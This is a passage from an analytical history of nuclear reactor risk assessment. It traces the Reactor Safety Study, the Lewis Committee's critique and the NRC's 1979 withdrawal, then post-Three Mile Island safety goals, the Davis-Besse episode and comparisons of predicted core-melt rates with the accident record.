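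Defenders of the comparisons reasonably argued that few people can tell whether one in 5 billion is a large risk without something to compare it with, and that WASH-740 had shown what happened when the government published a death toll with no usable probability. The study's stated purpose in making the comparisons was to provide perspective. Its main report added that opponents of nuclear power often raised the possibility of very large accidents, so it was important to compare these with other large disasters. The comparisons could have served these purposes while also including the cancers and showing where the record ended.

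### Whether comparisons reassure people

Research from the same period suggests that a low average death rate would not have answered the public's main worry. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), in *Rating the Risks*, asked three groups of laypeople in Oregon and a group of risk experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Two of the lay groups, students and members of the League of Women Voters, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it 20th. Yet the same two groups gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year, so they already believed roughly what the summary's table of individual risks was meant to teach them. But when the researchers asked about an especially disastrous year, many expected tens of thousands of deaths or more. The Reactor Safety Study's worst case was 3,300 early deaths, and about 45,000 later deaths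 if its highest cancer rate lasted 30 years.

In *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, a manual for chemical plant managers, Covello, Sandman and Slovic (1988) ranked types of comparison by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. Comparisons of the same risk at two times, or of a risk with a regulatory standard, were in the top group, and comparisons between alternative ways of doing the same thing were in the next. Comparisons with unrelated risks came last, and the manual advised managers to use them rarely and with great caution. The Executive Summary had used this lowest-ranked type, while a comparison of reactors with other sources of electricity would have been among the better ones.

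The ranking was itself a judgment, and it failed its first experimental test. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four diverse groups of people to rate 14 statements that the manual gave as examples of its categories. The statements concerned a hypothetical plant that released ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. The ratings showed no correlation with the manual's predictions. The participants did not live near the plant and had no history of conflict with its manager, so people in a real dispute might react differently. They also judged whether a statement was acceptable, and someone can find a comparison acceptable without being any less worried.

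## The Lewis Committee's review and the regulator's 1979 withdrawal

The NRC asked Harold Lewis's panel to review the whole Reactor Safety Study, not just its Executive Summary. The panel was to assess what the study had achieved, how its authors had handled criticism, and whether regulators should use the method. It met twelve times in just over a year and reported in September 1978. Four months later the NRC accepted the panel's findings and announced which parts of the study it no longer endorsed.

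### A panel of critics and defenders

Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had led a review of reactor safety for the American Physical Society in 1975. The NRC chose the other six members to include critics of the study, defenders of it and people who had taken no position. Frank von Hippel of Princeton had criticised the study publicly. Herbert Kouts had directed reactor safety research at the AEC and then at the NRC while Rasmussen's team was finishing its work. Walter Loewenstein came from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research organisation of the US electricity companies, and William Rowe came from the Environmental Protection Agency, which had published a critical review of the study. The others were Robert Budnitz of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and Fredrik Zachariasen, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology.

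The panel was balanced but not entirely independent. Saul Levine, who had been central to preparing the study and now ran the NRC's research office, helped Lewis redraft the panel's charter and draw up the list of members. In May 1978, before the report was finished, Lewis learned that Budnitz had accepted a job as Levine's deputy. Lewis kept him on the panel, arguing in a letter to the NRC's chairman that other members had biases far more open to criticism and that experience of a subject should not disqualify anyone from judging it.

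### A sound method and an unreliable number

Lewis and colleagues called the study a conscientious and honest effort. They thought its method could not be fundamentally flawed, because event trees and fault trees only set out the logic of an accident, and they wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to set priorities for research and inspection. But they did not trust the result. They were certain that the error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much, or whether the core-melt figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was too high or too low.

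The Lewis Committee could not tell whether Rasmussen's estimate was too high or too low because it had found errors in both directions and could not weigh them against each other. Rasmussen's team had raised the estimate by giving operators little credit for improvising, although improvisation had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry, and by often adopting regulators' deliberately pessimistic values. Missing accident routes and a weak treatment of common-cause failures had lowered it.

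The team had also applied its results to 98 reactors it had not studied, but had not widened the error bands. Peach Bottom, for example, had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of a meltdown after one type of shutdown failure by a factor of ten. Many other reactors lacked this feature in 1975.

Some of the statistical faults mattered little. The team fitted lognormal distributions to data that did not look lognormal, but the panel thought this would rarely cause an error of more than a factor of two or three. The team also "smoothed" its results by adding 10% of the neighbouring categories' probabilities to the probability of each category of radioactive release. The panel called this plain wrong, although it raised the estimated risk, and said there would have been an outcry if the smoothing had lowered the estimate.

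### The square-root bounding model

The harshest criticism concerned a calculation about control rods, which stop a reactor's chain reaction when inserted. Rasmussen's team wanted to know how likely it was that three particular neighbouring rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail to go in during a scram, or rapid emergency insertion. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts, but nobody knew how often one cause would disable several.

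In principle, an analyst can handle such doubt by listing every plausible model of the system and averaging over them:

P = Σ P(M) × Q(M)

Here P(M) is the probability of failure if model M is correct, and Q(M) is the analyst's degree of belief in that model. Lewis and colleagues did not object to this, as long as people who know the system choose the values of Q(M).

But the team could not list every model, so it built one meant to give a lower bound and another meant to give an upper bound. It then assumed that the true value followed a lognormal distribution, with the two bounds symmetric around the median on a logarithmic scale. The median was therefore the geometric mean of the bounds, which is the square root of their product.

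| Calculation | Chance that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
| Lower bound: rods fail independently | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹² |
| Upper bound: in 1% of cases where one rod fails, all three do | 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ |
| Geometric mean, which the team used | 10⁻⁹ |
| Ordinary average of the two bounds | 5 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly 10⁻⁶ |

The panel wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound assumed that common-cause failures never happen, although the calculation was meant to allow for them. Nothing suggested that the true value lay midway between the bounds. If the team had chosen a normal distribution instead of a lognormal one, an equally arbitrary choice, its answer would have been 500 times higher.

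If the two models are the only candidates, the averaging formula gives the team's figure of 10⁻⁹ only for someone who is 99.9% sure that the rods fail independently. Someone who gives the upper model a 10% chance of being right should put the probability at 10⁻⁷, a hundred times higher. The lognormal assumption does not justify the team's figure either, because the geometric mean is the median of that distribution. If the two bounds mark its 5th and 95th percentiles, its mean is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, higher than the team's own upper bound.

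The panel preferred a later analysis by the NRC's staff, based on operating experience. During a test at the Kahl reactor in Germany, engineers had found the whole scram system inoperable because the plastic coating on new relays had not cured properly. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years, or about 1.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would last two weeks on average before anyone found it. The chance that the system would be inoperable when needed was therefore about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the study's estimate.

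This comparison is less damaging to the study than the algebra. By the study's own rule for a single occurrence, the true rate could be as much as 20 times lower than the observed one, and that range includes the study's estimate. The Kahl fault might also have been a freak event, although the staff pointed out that tests at the Monticello plant in the United States had revealed a similar problem before the plant started operating. So the record suggests that the study's figure for the whole scram system was somewhat low, while the figure for the three rods had almost no basis. The panel advised analysts with so little data to give bounds and carry them through the calculation instead of producing a single number. It also thought the NRC's staff should have stopped defending the rod calculation much earlier.

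### When the panel trusted judgment

The panel still accepted subjective probabilities, which it had defended with its horse-race example. It pointed out that the study could not have reached any numerical conclusions about failure without them. It trusted them where the judges had relevant experience, which they lacked for the pressure vessel, and it wanted analysts to label each judgment and state its limits. Rasmussen's team often did not make clear whether a number was a measurement, the output of a model or someone's opinion.

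The choice of experts also affected the error bands. Lewis and colleagues found that the team's radiation advisers, though eminent, did not represent the full range of scholarly opinion, so their stated uncertainty was too narrow. The study allowed for cancer deaths up to three times its central estimate. The panel thought an upper limit of about five times that estimate, and certainly no more than ten, would cover most of the disagreement among biologists about low dose rates.

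A model can be worse than an expert if it leaves out what people already know. After the Browns Ferry fire, the team calculated the chance that the last four pressure relief valves, which failed after five and a half hours, would have failed earlier, when the reactor needed more cooling water. It assumed that failures occur at random at a constant rate, set the average time to failure at the observed five and a half hours, and got 63%. But this method gives 63% whatever the observed time is. The valves had failed because the tank that supplied them all with compressed air was empty. The panel noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just covered 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of covering 500 on the next.

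### Completeness, fires and earthquakes

Lewis and colleagues counted a missing accident route as significant if it would at least double the total risk, and they disagreed about how likely such an omission was. Nobody had found one in the three years since the study came out. Operating experience could test a core-melt rate of one in several hundred reactor-years, and the study's rate was less than 100 times lower. Some members therefore also argued that if an unknown route dominated the risk, partial failures along it should have begun to appear. They concluded that omissions might raise the total risk by a small factor but not by ten or more. Other members had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

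The argument from the record works only if engineers recognise the warnings, and the panel conceded that Browns Ferry might have been one. Rasmussen's team had estimated a 1 in 300 chance that the fire there would lead to a meltdown. The panel declined to judge this estimate because few of the events in the fire were random in a way that would justify assigning probabilities to other outcomes. It thought people had spent too much effort arguing over whether the fire was a near miss and too little learning from it about quality control, human behaviour and common causes.

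The earthquake estimate had a more definite flaw. The team had assumed that at least two safety systems must fail to cause a meltdown, but it forgot to multiply by the number of possible pairs. It then used the square-root method to estimate how often a pair would fail together, though the method was poorly suited to earthquakes, which shake the whole plant at once. Two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, Hsieh and Okrent, had allowed for mistakes in design and construction and concluded that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk. The panel did not choose between the two results. It said that nobody had yet done an analysis good enough to settle the matter, and it called for one.

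### Why outsiders could not check the study

The Reactor Safety Study was nearly a foot thick and had no index. Panel members who tried to trace a calculation had to go from the main report to one appendix and then another. One appendix repeated about thirty pages of the main report word for word without saying so. These faults mattered because nobody can test such a calculation against real meltdowns, so most of the assurance has to come from other specialists repeating the work.

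Few people were available to review the draft. Most of those qualified worked in the nuclear industry, and reviewers had little time before the final version. Lewis and his colleagues complained that a "peer comment" had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything", so that good criticism was lost among the rest. They also found the team's replies defensive. One company's reviewer told them that 34 of the 45 deficiencies he had counted in the draft were still in the final report.

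Two of the replies show the problem. To defend fault trees, the team had published 50 comparisons in which observed failure rates were within a factor of four of the predictions. But the successes were for simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on one component with a known record, so they hardly tested whether a fault tree can combine many components correctly. When critics raised the danger of contaminated groundwater, the team answered that radioactive strontium in a small river would stay well below the legal limit. The panel repeated the calculation with the study's own numbers and got a level ten times the limit.

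The Union of Concerned Scientists went further and accused the team of dishonesty. Gilbert, a team member, had written that the team could either collect only evidence that quality control at nuclear plants worked or examine the defects that inspectors had found. He recommended examining the defects. The panel rejected the accusation but strongly disapproved of anyone having seriously considered collecting only favorable evidence. A draft section on quality control was left out of the final report. Gilbert told the panel that the omission was right because opponents of nuclear power could have misused the section's facts. Von Hippel dissociated himself from the panel's discussion of the affair.

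### Von Hippel's doubt and EPRI's reply

Von Hippel recorded a more basic disagreement in footnotes. He doubted that anyone could apply the method to something as complex as a nuclear plant and be highly confident that the total chance of core melt was well below the limit set by experience. That limit was about 1 in 100 per reactor-year, 200 times the study's estimate.

His objection applies even if nobody finds a particular mistake in the analysis, because analysts can add up only the routes to an accident that they know, while the operating record also includes the ones they have missed. Taken strictly, though, it would mean that nobody could claim a new technology was safer than its short record shows, even if engineers had tested all of its parts thousands of times. The strength of the objection depends largely on how often serious accidents have come from combinations of events that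 nobody had listed, and in 1978 there was very little evidence about that.

In its reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, EPRI agreed with the panel on most issues, but not on scram failures or on whether the direction of the study's error was unknowable. It argued that the study's results could be too optimistic by a factor of less than 4, and that the mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12. The study's figures imply a mean of about 1 in 12,000 per reactor-year, so EPRI's factors give a most likely rate of about 1 in 150,000 and a worst case of about 1 in 3,000.

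EPRI's members sold nuclear electricity, so it had an interest in a low figure. But it also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, a harsher judgment than the panel had been willing to quantify. EPRI's claim to know the maximum error is hard to reconcile with von Hippel's point, because the risk from a missing accident route has no obvious upper limit except the one set by experience.

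### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

Before responding, the NRC checked how far it had relied on the study. Harold Denton, who ran reactor licensing, surveyed the staff in late 1978, and Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the agency, later sent the results to an appeal board. Denton found many references to the study but only three uses that needed reconsideration. In one, the staff had told an advisory committee that a meltdown caused by independent failures of a plant's two direct-current power supplies was "so unlikely as to be incredible". The staff now had to recheck whether that analysis used the square-root method. Denton also admitted that most of the agency's letters about the study had not properly described its uncertainties.

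The commissioners discussed a draft response on 14 December 1978. According to *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff*, an unofficial transcript from the NRC (1978), the draft criticised how the agency had described the study but not the Executive Summary itself. The staff explained that the study group, not the agency, had written the summary. Commissioner John Ahearne asked whether the group's members had not been agency employees. The meeting also revealed that the NRC had done little checking before it praised the study in 1975. A few staff members had spent two weeks on proofs of the final report, without seeing the summary or the details of the consequence model.

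The policy statement of 18 January 1979, which Hendrie sent to Congress, went further than the draft. The NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It accepted that nobody should use the study's absolute risk figures uncritically, and said it did not regard the estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. But it did not withdraw the study, and staff could still use parts of it where the data were adequate. The NRC also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in its decisions.

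Instructions to the staff turned this into rules:

| Use | Rule |
|---|---|
| Comparing reactors with other hazards | State the wide uncertainty, and note that it is hard to have high confidence in estimates far below the values set by experience |
| Ranking accident sequences | Allowed where the cases are similar enough that poor data do not invalidate the comparison |
| Giving an absolute failure probability for a subsystem | Only with adequate data, and with either a stated uncertainty or a deliberately pessimistic analysis |
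| Using the study's probabilities in a regulatory decision | Never as the main basis, but allowed for comparing designs or requirements if staff consider the panel's criticisms |
| Using the consequence model to license a particular site | Not until researchers have refined and tested it, though it may support relative comparisons |

The staff also had to send the panel's report and the policy statement to everyone known to have received the study. The rule on comparisons with other hazards adopted much of von Hippel's footnote, which the rest of the panel had not endorsed.

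The permission for relative uses was controversial. At the December meeting, Ahearne recalled Harold Lewis saying that the uncertainties were too large for the numbers to be used even relatively. The staff thought this went too far, and the panel's written report supports their view, since it recommends ranking. But the control rods show why Ahearne had a point. The study ranked transients as the dominant source of risk in boiling-water reactors and a lesser one in pressurised-water reactors. Lewis and colleagues noted that both conclusions depended heavily on the estimated chance of a failed scram. The square-root method had affected only some sequences, so it could have changed the order in which they ranked.

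The NRC gave its staff until 30 June 1979 to write detailed procedures for using risk assessment. The accident at Three Mile Island happened on 28 March, ten weeks after the policy statement.

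## How risk assessment returned to nuclear regulation after Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but the backup pumps delivered no water because someone had left valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped. The President's Commission on the accident found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators assumed the valve had closed, and they turned off pumps that the core needed. The leak lasted more than two hours. Part of the core melted, but little radioactivity escaped and the health effects were negligible.

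### What the Reactor Safety Study had foreseen

Wellock writes that the 1975 study had "prophetically" identified key weaknesses that led to the accident, and he is right about the type of accident. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks, transients and human errors above large pipe breaks, and Three Mile Island combined all three. The team had even calculated the chance that workers at Surry would leave the auxiliary feedwater valves closed. The three categories cover much of what can go wrong in a plant, but the ranking was still a real prediction because regulators were concentrating on large breaks.

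The study did not include the sequence of events that occurred at Three Mile Island. Bartel notes that its analysis of the Surry plant included no case in which operators misread a meter and turned off pumps they needed. Surry had a Westinghouse reactor, while Three Mile Island had a Babcock & Wilcox design with different steam generators, so their accident sequences are not directly comparable. Bartel credits the study with predicting that the containment would hold, but the accident was only a mild test of that prediction because the molten fuel never left the reactor vessel.

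Hardly anyone had acted on the ranking. Lewis and colleagues had complained about this six months before the accident, and the President's Commission found that the NRC had paid too little attention to leaks of this size. The plant's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not say that the reactor would keep losing coolant until the operators closed a second valve. A regulator who took the ranking seriously might well have asked for a revised procedure, which would have cost very little.

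### Setting numerical safety goals

The accident revived interest in PRA. Researchers at national laboratories developed methods for assessing the risks from earthquakes, fires and human error, which the 1975 study had treated poorly. In 1981 and 1982 the owners of two plants with unusually large populations nearby, Zion near Chicago and Indian Point near New York, completed full assessments that covered fires and earthquakes as well as equipment failures.

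But the NRC had no standard for judging such results. The law required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define it. On 16 May 1979, seven weeks after the accident, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, recommended numerical goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history, describes what followed.

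In its trial version of 1980, the committee compared reactors with coal plants, their main competitor, as Lewis and colleagues had wanted. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. For a nuclear plant, it proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and a goal of fewer than two. It also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 early deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000.

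The NRC adopted a simpler policy in August 1986. It set two numerical objectives, each at 0.1% of a risk people already face. Kadak (2008) gives the resulting numbers in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| Risk from the plant | People considered | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Early death from an accident | Average person within 1 mile of the site | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or 5 in 10 million per year |
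| Death from cancer | Population within 10 miles | 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer, or 2 in a million per year |

Both objectives concern the risk to individuals, so they give no extra weight to a single large disaster and do not count land that people have to abandon. A plant could in principle have an accident like Three Mile Island every ten years and still meet both objectives, because that accident harmed almost nobody.

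Drafts from 1982 and 1983 had dealt with this by also limiting core melts to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The commissioners left that number out of the 1986 policy, then revived it in a June 1990 memorandum as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for rules on preventing accidents. They told the staff not to impose it as a requirement. If core damage occurs at the benchmark rate, a plant meets the early-death objective only if such an accident gives a person living within a mile less than a 1 in 200 chance of early death. For cancer, the corresponding limit is 1 in 50. Across 100 reactors, the benchmark allows an average of one core-damage accident per century.

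The 1986 policy required mean estimates, which removed one source of confusion in the Reactor Safety Study. It also proposed that a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". The staff worked on a definition until 1993. They concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and asked to stop. In 2000, the staff proposed making the prevention of core damage a safety goal in its own right. The commissioners later refused, and an NRC record of the decision describes goals as "not limits".

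### Expert panels in NUREG-1150

The goals made good estimates more useful, and the NRC was already preparing a successor to its 1975 study. *Severe Accident Risks*, known to specialists as NUREG-1150, assessed five plants and came out in final form in December 1990. Much of the risk depended on what happens inside a reactor during a meltdown. There were few data on this, so the analysts needed expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting specialists to state probabilities.

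The analysts' first draft, dated February 1987, went to the public, the American Nuclear Society and two review panels, according to a later NRC briefing. Critics wanted clear principles for choosing experts and using their opinions, and the analysts redesigned the procedure.

In the new version, the analysts picked issues that could substantially change the estimated risk and that existing methods could not resolve. They chose experts with a range of views and wrote a statement of each issue so that everyone answered the same question. The experts then received training in expressing uncertainty as probabilities and avoiding common biases, such as giving ranges that are too narrow. Each expert prepared an analysis and discussed it with the rest of the panel before giving probabilities. If an expert had divided a question into parts, the analysts combined them. They then averaged the experts'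 distributions with equal weight and asked the panel to check the result.

The choice of averaging rule matters a great deal when experts disagree. Suppose four experts put the chance that a containment fails at 1 in 1,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 48, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it. The geometric mean, which Rasmussen's team had used for the control rods, would be about 1 in 400. The arithmetic mean preserves a pessimistic minority view that the geometric mean would mostly suppress, but adding or removing one panel member can change it severalfold.

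A second draft of NUREG-1150 appeared in June 1989. The NRC set up another review committee under Herbert Kouts, who had served on Harold Lewis's panel. The committee included members from German and Swedish nuclear safety organisations (*Special committee review of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's severe accident risks report*). This was much closer to a proper peer review than the 1975 review. Taylor (1990) sent the results to the commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, with the staff's plan to finish the study.

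The analysts found that the redesign had improved how experts were chosen and trained, how questions were framed and how answers were combined, but that it took a lot of time and money. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories and other institutions, calls the formal process one of the study's major contributions. The process made the judgments easier to trace, but there have been too few meltdowns to tell whether it made them more accurate.

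Bartel reports that the results were similar to those of 1975 but showed the plants to be safer. The analysts had more than 15 years of additional research and operating data.

### The 1995 policy and limits on added risk

In 1988 the NRC asked the owner of every US nuclear plant to examine it for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. These examinations gave the agency a core damage frequency for each reactor, whereas in 1975 it had extrapolated from two reactors.

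A policy statement of 1995 called for more use of PRA "in all regulatory matters", as far as the methods and data allowed. PRA was to complement defence in depth, the older principle of providing several layers of protection in case one fails. In 1998 the NRC turned this into a procedure, Regulatory Guide 1.174, for owners who want to change the terms of a plant's licence. It sets limits on how much a change may add to the core damage frequency:

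| Added core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the staff treat the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | They generally consider it without further analysis |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | They consider it, but require more analysis |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | They generally refuse it |

Keeping any increase in risk small is only one of the guide's five principles. The plant must also comply with existing rules, keep enough defence in depth, keep adequate safety margins and monitor the effects of the change. The guide gives no method for weighing the principles against each other.

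### Evidence that the method helped

PRA's clearest benefit is that it directed attention to hazards that the older approach had underrated. The Reactor Safety Study had identified station blackout, the loss of both grid power and emergency generators, as an important route to core damage. The NRC did not require plants to be able to cope with a blackout until 1988, 13 years later, so the finding alone was not enough to produce a rule. Repairs at individual plants could be quicker, and the industry dealt with the check-valve problem from the Surry analysis within three years.

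It is harder to show that PRA reduced the overall number of accidents. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review of Wellock's book *Safe Enough?*, reports that the rate of nuclear "events", mostly small failures, fell by more than a factor of four after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The reviewer credits PRA, but the industry also improved its training, control rooms and procedures after those accidents. The decline does not show how much each change contributed.

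### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a near-twin of Three Mile Island, came close to disaster on 9 June 1985, when it lost its feedwater and a relief valve stuck open, as one had at Three Mile Island in 1979. Astral Codex Ten recounts how two operators ran to locked basement rooms to restart the pumps by hand.

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If such a crack went far enough, the pressure could eject the nozzle and leave a hole. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. The NRC had no guidance on shutdowns, so its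 staff used the agency's five principles for licence changes, and in September they concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of them. They drafted an order to shut the plant down. But in late November the company offered to shut it down on 16 February, and the agency accepted within days.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of Congress, reconstructs the risk estimate. The NRC put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a medium-sized leak at 1 in 50 per year. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such a leak would lead to core damage, 1 in 370. Multiplied together, these give a 1 in 18,500 chance of core damage per year from a cracked nozzle, which roughly doubled the plant's core damage frequency. The NRC put the risk for the seven weeks of delay at 1 in 200,000, although a proportional share of the annual rate would be about 1 in 140,000.

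Even these estimates exceeded the agency's own limits. The annual increase was five times the level above which staff generally refuse a licence change. The seven-week figure was ten times the limit in separate guidance on relaxing a plant's operating specifications. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary, and that the agency had allowed much higher risks at other plants.

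When FirstEnergy inspected the lid in March 2002, it found three cracked nozzles, consistent with the staff's prediction. It also found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through the cracks and eaten through six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking.

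The staff had analysed the cracks fairly well, but their estimate left out corrosion. They believed leaking water would flash to steam and leave dry, harmless crystals. The omission is hard to excuse, because the NRC had warned owners about boric acid corrosion in 1988 and knew about similar problems in France. A 1994 memorandum had noted that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, but the agency set the danger aside because some analyses suggested serious damage would take at least six to nine years.

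If the lining had burst, only the emergency cooling systems could have prevented a meltdown. FirstEnergy itself put the chance of core damage in that case at 1 in 370, which is 540 times the NRC's estimate for the whole delay. The NRC did not analyse the uncertainty in its estimate. GAO's consultants thought the uncertainty would have been large enough to make the estimate of questionable value.

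It is unclear how much the estimate influenced the decision. Some officials told GAO that they had relied on it, another had ignored it, and one had wanted a shutdown because the data were too poor for a probabilistic decision. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had largely wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency denied this, and GAO found no records to settle the matter. GAO's consultants thought the estimate had played an important role. But PRA was not solely to blame, because staff would have refused the delay if they had applied the written limits, even using the flawed number.

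### Whether risk-informed rules improved safety or relaxed it

Supporters argue that a regulator with limited staff has to set priorities, and that PRA is a better way to do this than adding one safety system after another. Behr (2021), in *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate*, quotes Wellock as writing that several small mishaps, such as human errors or equipment faults, could cause serious trouble, as Three Mile Island had shown. Analysts can use PRA to look for such combinations, while the older approach began with a few severe accidents that engineers considered credible. Supporters can also point to Saul Levine's comparison of the regulations with the results of the 1975 study, in which he found some rules too strict and others inadequate.

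The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that plant risk studies made unrealistic assumptions and did not have to meet quality standards. For example, a constant failure rate taken from the middle years of equipment's life will be too low for an old plant, because failure rates often follow a "bathtub" curve, high for new equipment, low for years and then high again as parts wear out. Critics also thought that the NRC used risk estimates selectively. A critique published by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, accused the NRC of knowingly violating its own safety policies at Davis-Besse. The NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft report was not balanced and argued that the agency has to rely on plant owners for complete and accurate information.

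GAO's evidence partly supports the critics. Under the risk-informed approach, systems the NRC considered less important received little oversight, and officials said the vessel head was "not on the radar screen". Inspection hours fell by more than a third between 1995 and 2001, though GAO did not show that PRA caused the cut. France, by contrast, had required extensive inspections of the nozzles and was replacing vessel heads that showed signs of cracking. Japan replaced the most susceptible vessel heads before finding any cracks.

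The record suggests that PRA improved safety most when engineers used it to look for weaknesses, and was least reliable when an owner needed a low risk estimate to keep operating. Missing an accident route while looking for weaknesses leaves the plant no worse off than before, but missing one when justifying continued operation can make a dangerous plant look acceptable. The NRC's task force on Davis-Besse recommended that the agency evaluate its methods for analysing the risk from passive components such as reactor vessels, but by March 2004 the agency had postponed this work indefinitely.

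### US rules in 2026

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. During that revision, the agency affirmed Part 53, a new rule for licensing advanced reactors, on 25 March 2026, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The rule took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. It is optional, so developers can still use the older routes. The NRC expects it to make licensing faster and cheaper, partly by giving developers more flexibility in design and operation based on risk analyses. The 1986 safety goals were still NRC policy in August 2025, when the agency published its history of them.

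Part 53 extends risk-informed licensing to designs with much less operating experience than today's plants. Some advanced reactors, for example, use a liquid sodium coolant, which can burn on contact with air or water. Christopher Hanson, then the NRC's chairman, said in 2021 that rules for such reactors should use risk estimates but require defence in depth where data are missing. Behr reports that Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists went further, arguing that the NRC should not approve commercial plants until developers had finished testing the new technologies in full-scale prototypes.

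## Predicted reactor core damage against the accident record

By 17 January 2026 the world's power reactors had run for 20,551 reactor-years, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States accounts for about 5,070 of these, based on the total of 4,973 by the end of 2024 in the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025) plus about 94 for 2025. The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, which would mean about one worldwide so far. Researchers have counted between three and eleven.

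### Which accidents to count

There is no official list of core-damage accidents, so researchers compile their own. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted. They are Saint-Laurent A-1 in France (1969), where 50 kilograms of fuel melted; Three Mile Island (1979); Saint-Laurent A-2 (1980); Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986); Greifswald 5 in East Germany (1989); and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011). He left out accidents at Enrico Fermi 1 in Michigan (1966) and Lucens in Switzerland (1969) because he considered those plants experimental. But the IAEA's database of power reactors covers both plants, so the total operating time includes theirs even though Raju's list omits their accidents.

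*General Conclusions*, a book chapter on military and civil nuclear accidents, uses a wider count of 11 core melts. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) includes only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which can be counted as three events or five reactors. The table applies these counts to the 20,551 reactor-years. Its last column gives the probability of at least that many separate events if the true rate were 1 in 20,000.

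| Accidents included | Rate with Fukushima as three | Rate with Fukushima as one | Chance of so many events at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest count (11 reactors) | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Raju's list (8 reactors) | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 12 |
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima only | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 10,300 | 1 in 4 |

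Raju calls it incorrect to count Fukushima once, because each of the three reactors contributed its own operating years to the total. Counting them separately is right for estimating how many reactors will be wrecked. But the test in the last column assumes that accidents are independent, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they have to count as one event in that test.

Chernobyl's design differed greatly from that of US reactors, so someone estimating the risk at Surry can reasonably leave the accident out. An estimate of when the world will next have a meltdown has to include it, because ten reactors of the same broad type were still operating in Russia at the end of 2024.

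Whether to count partial melts matters most when judging the 1975 study. Rasmussen's team calculated the chance of a large-scale core melt, so a 50-kilogram melt in a French gas-cooled reactor is not a fair test of its number. On the narrower count of three events, 1 in 20,000 looks too low but is not ruled out. Even six events would be unsurprising at the top of the study's stated range, 1 in 4,000. The US record is even less informative. At 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one core melt in 5,070 reactor-years is 22%. EPRI's most likely rate of about 1 in 150,000, from its reply to the Lewis panel, fits the US record much less well, because it implies only a 3% chance of even one core melt by now.

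### Updating an estimate after one accident

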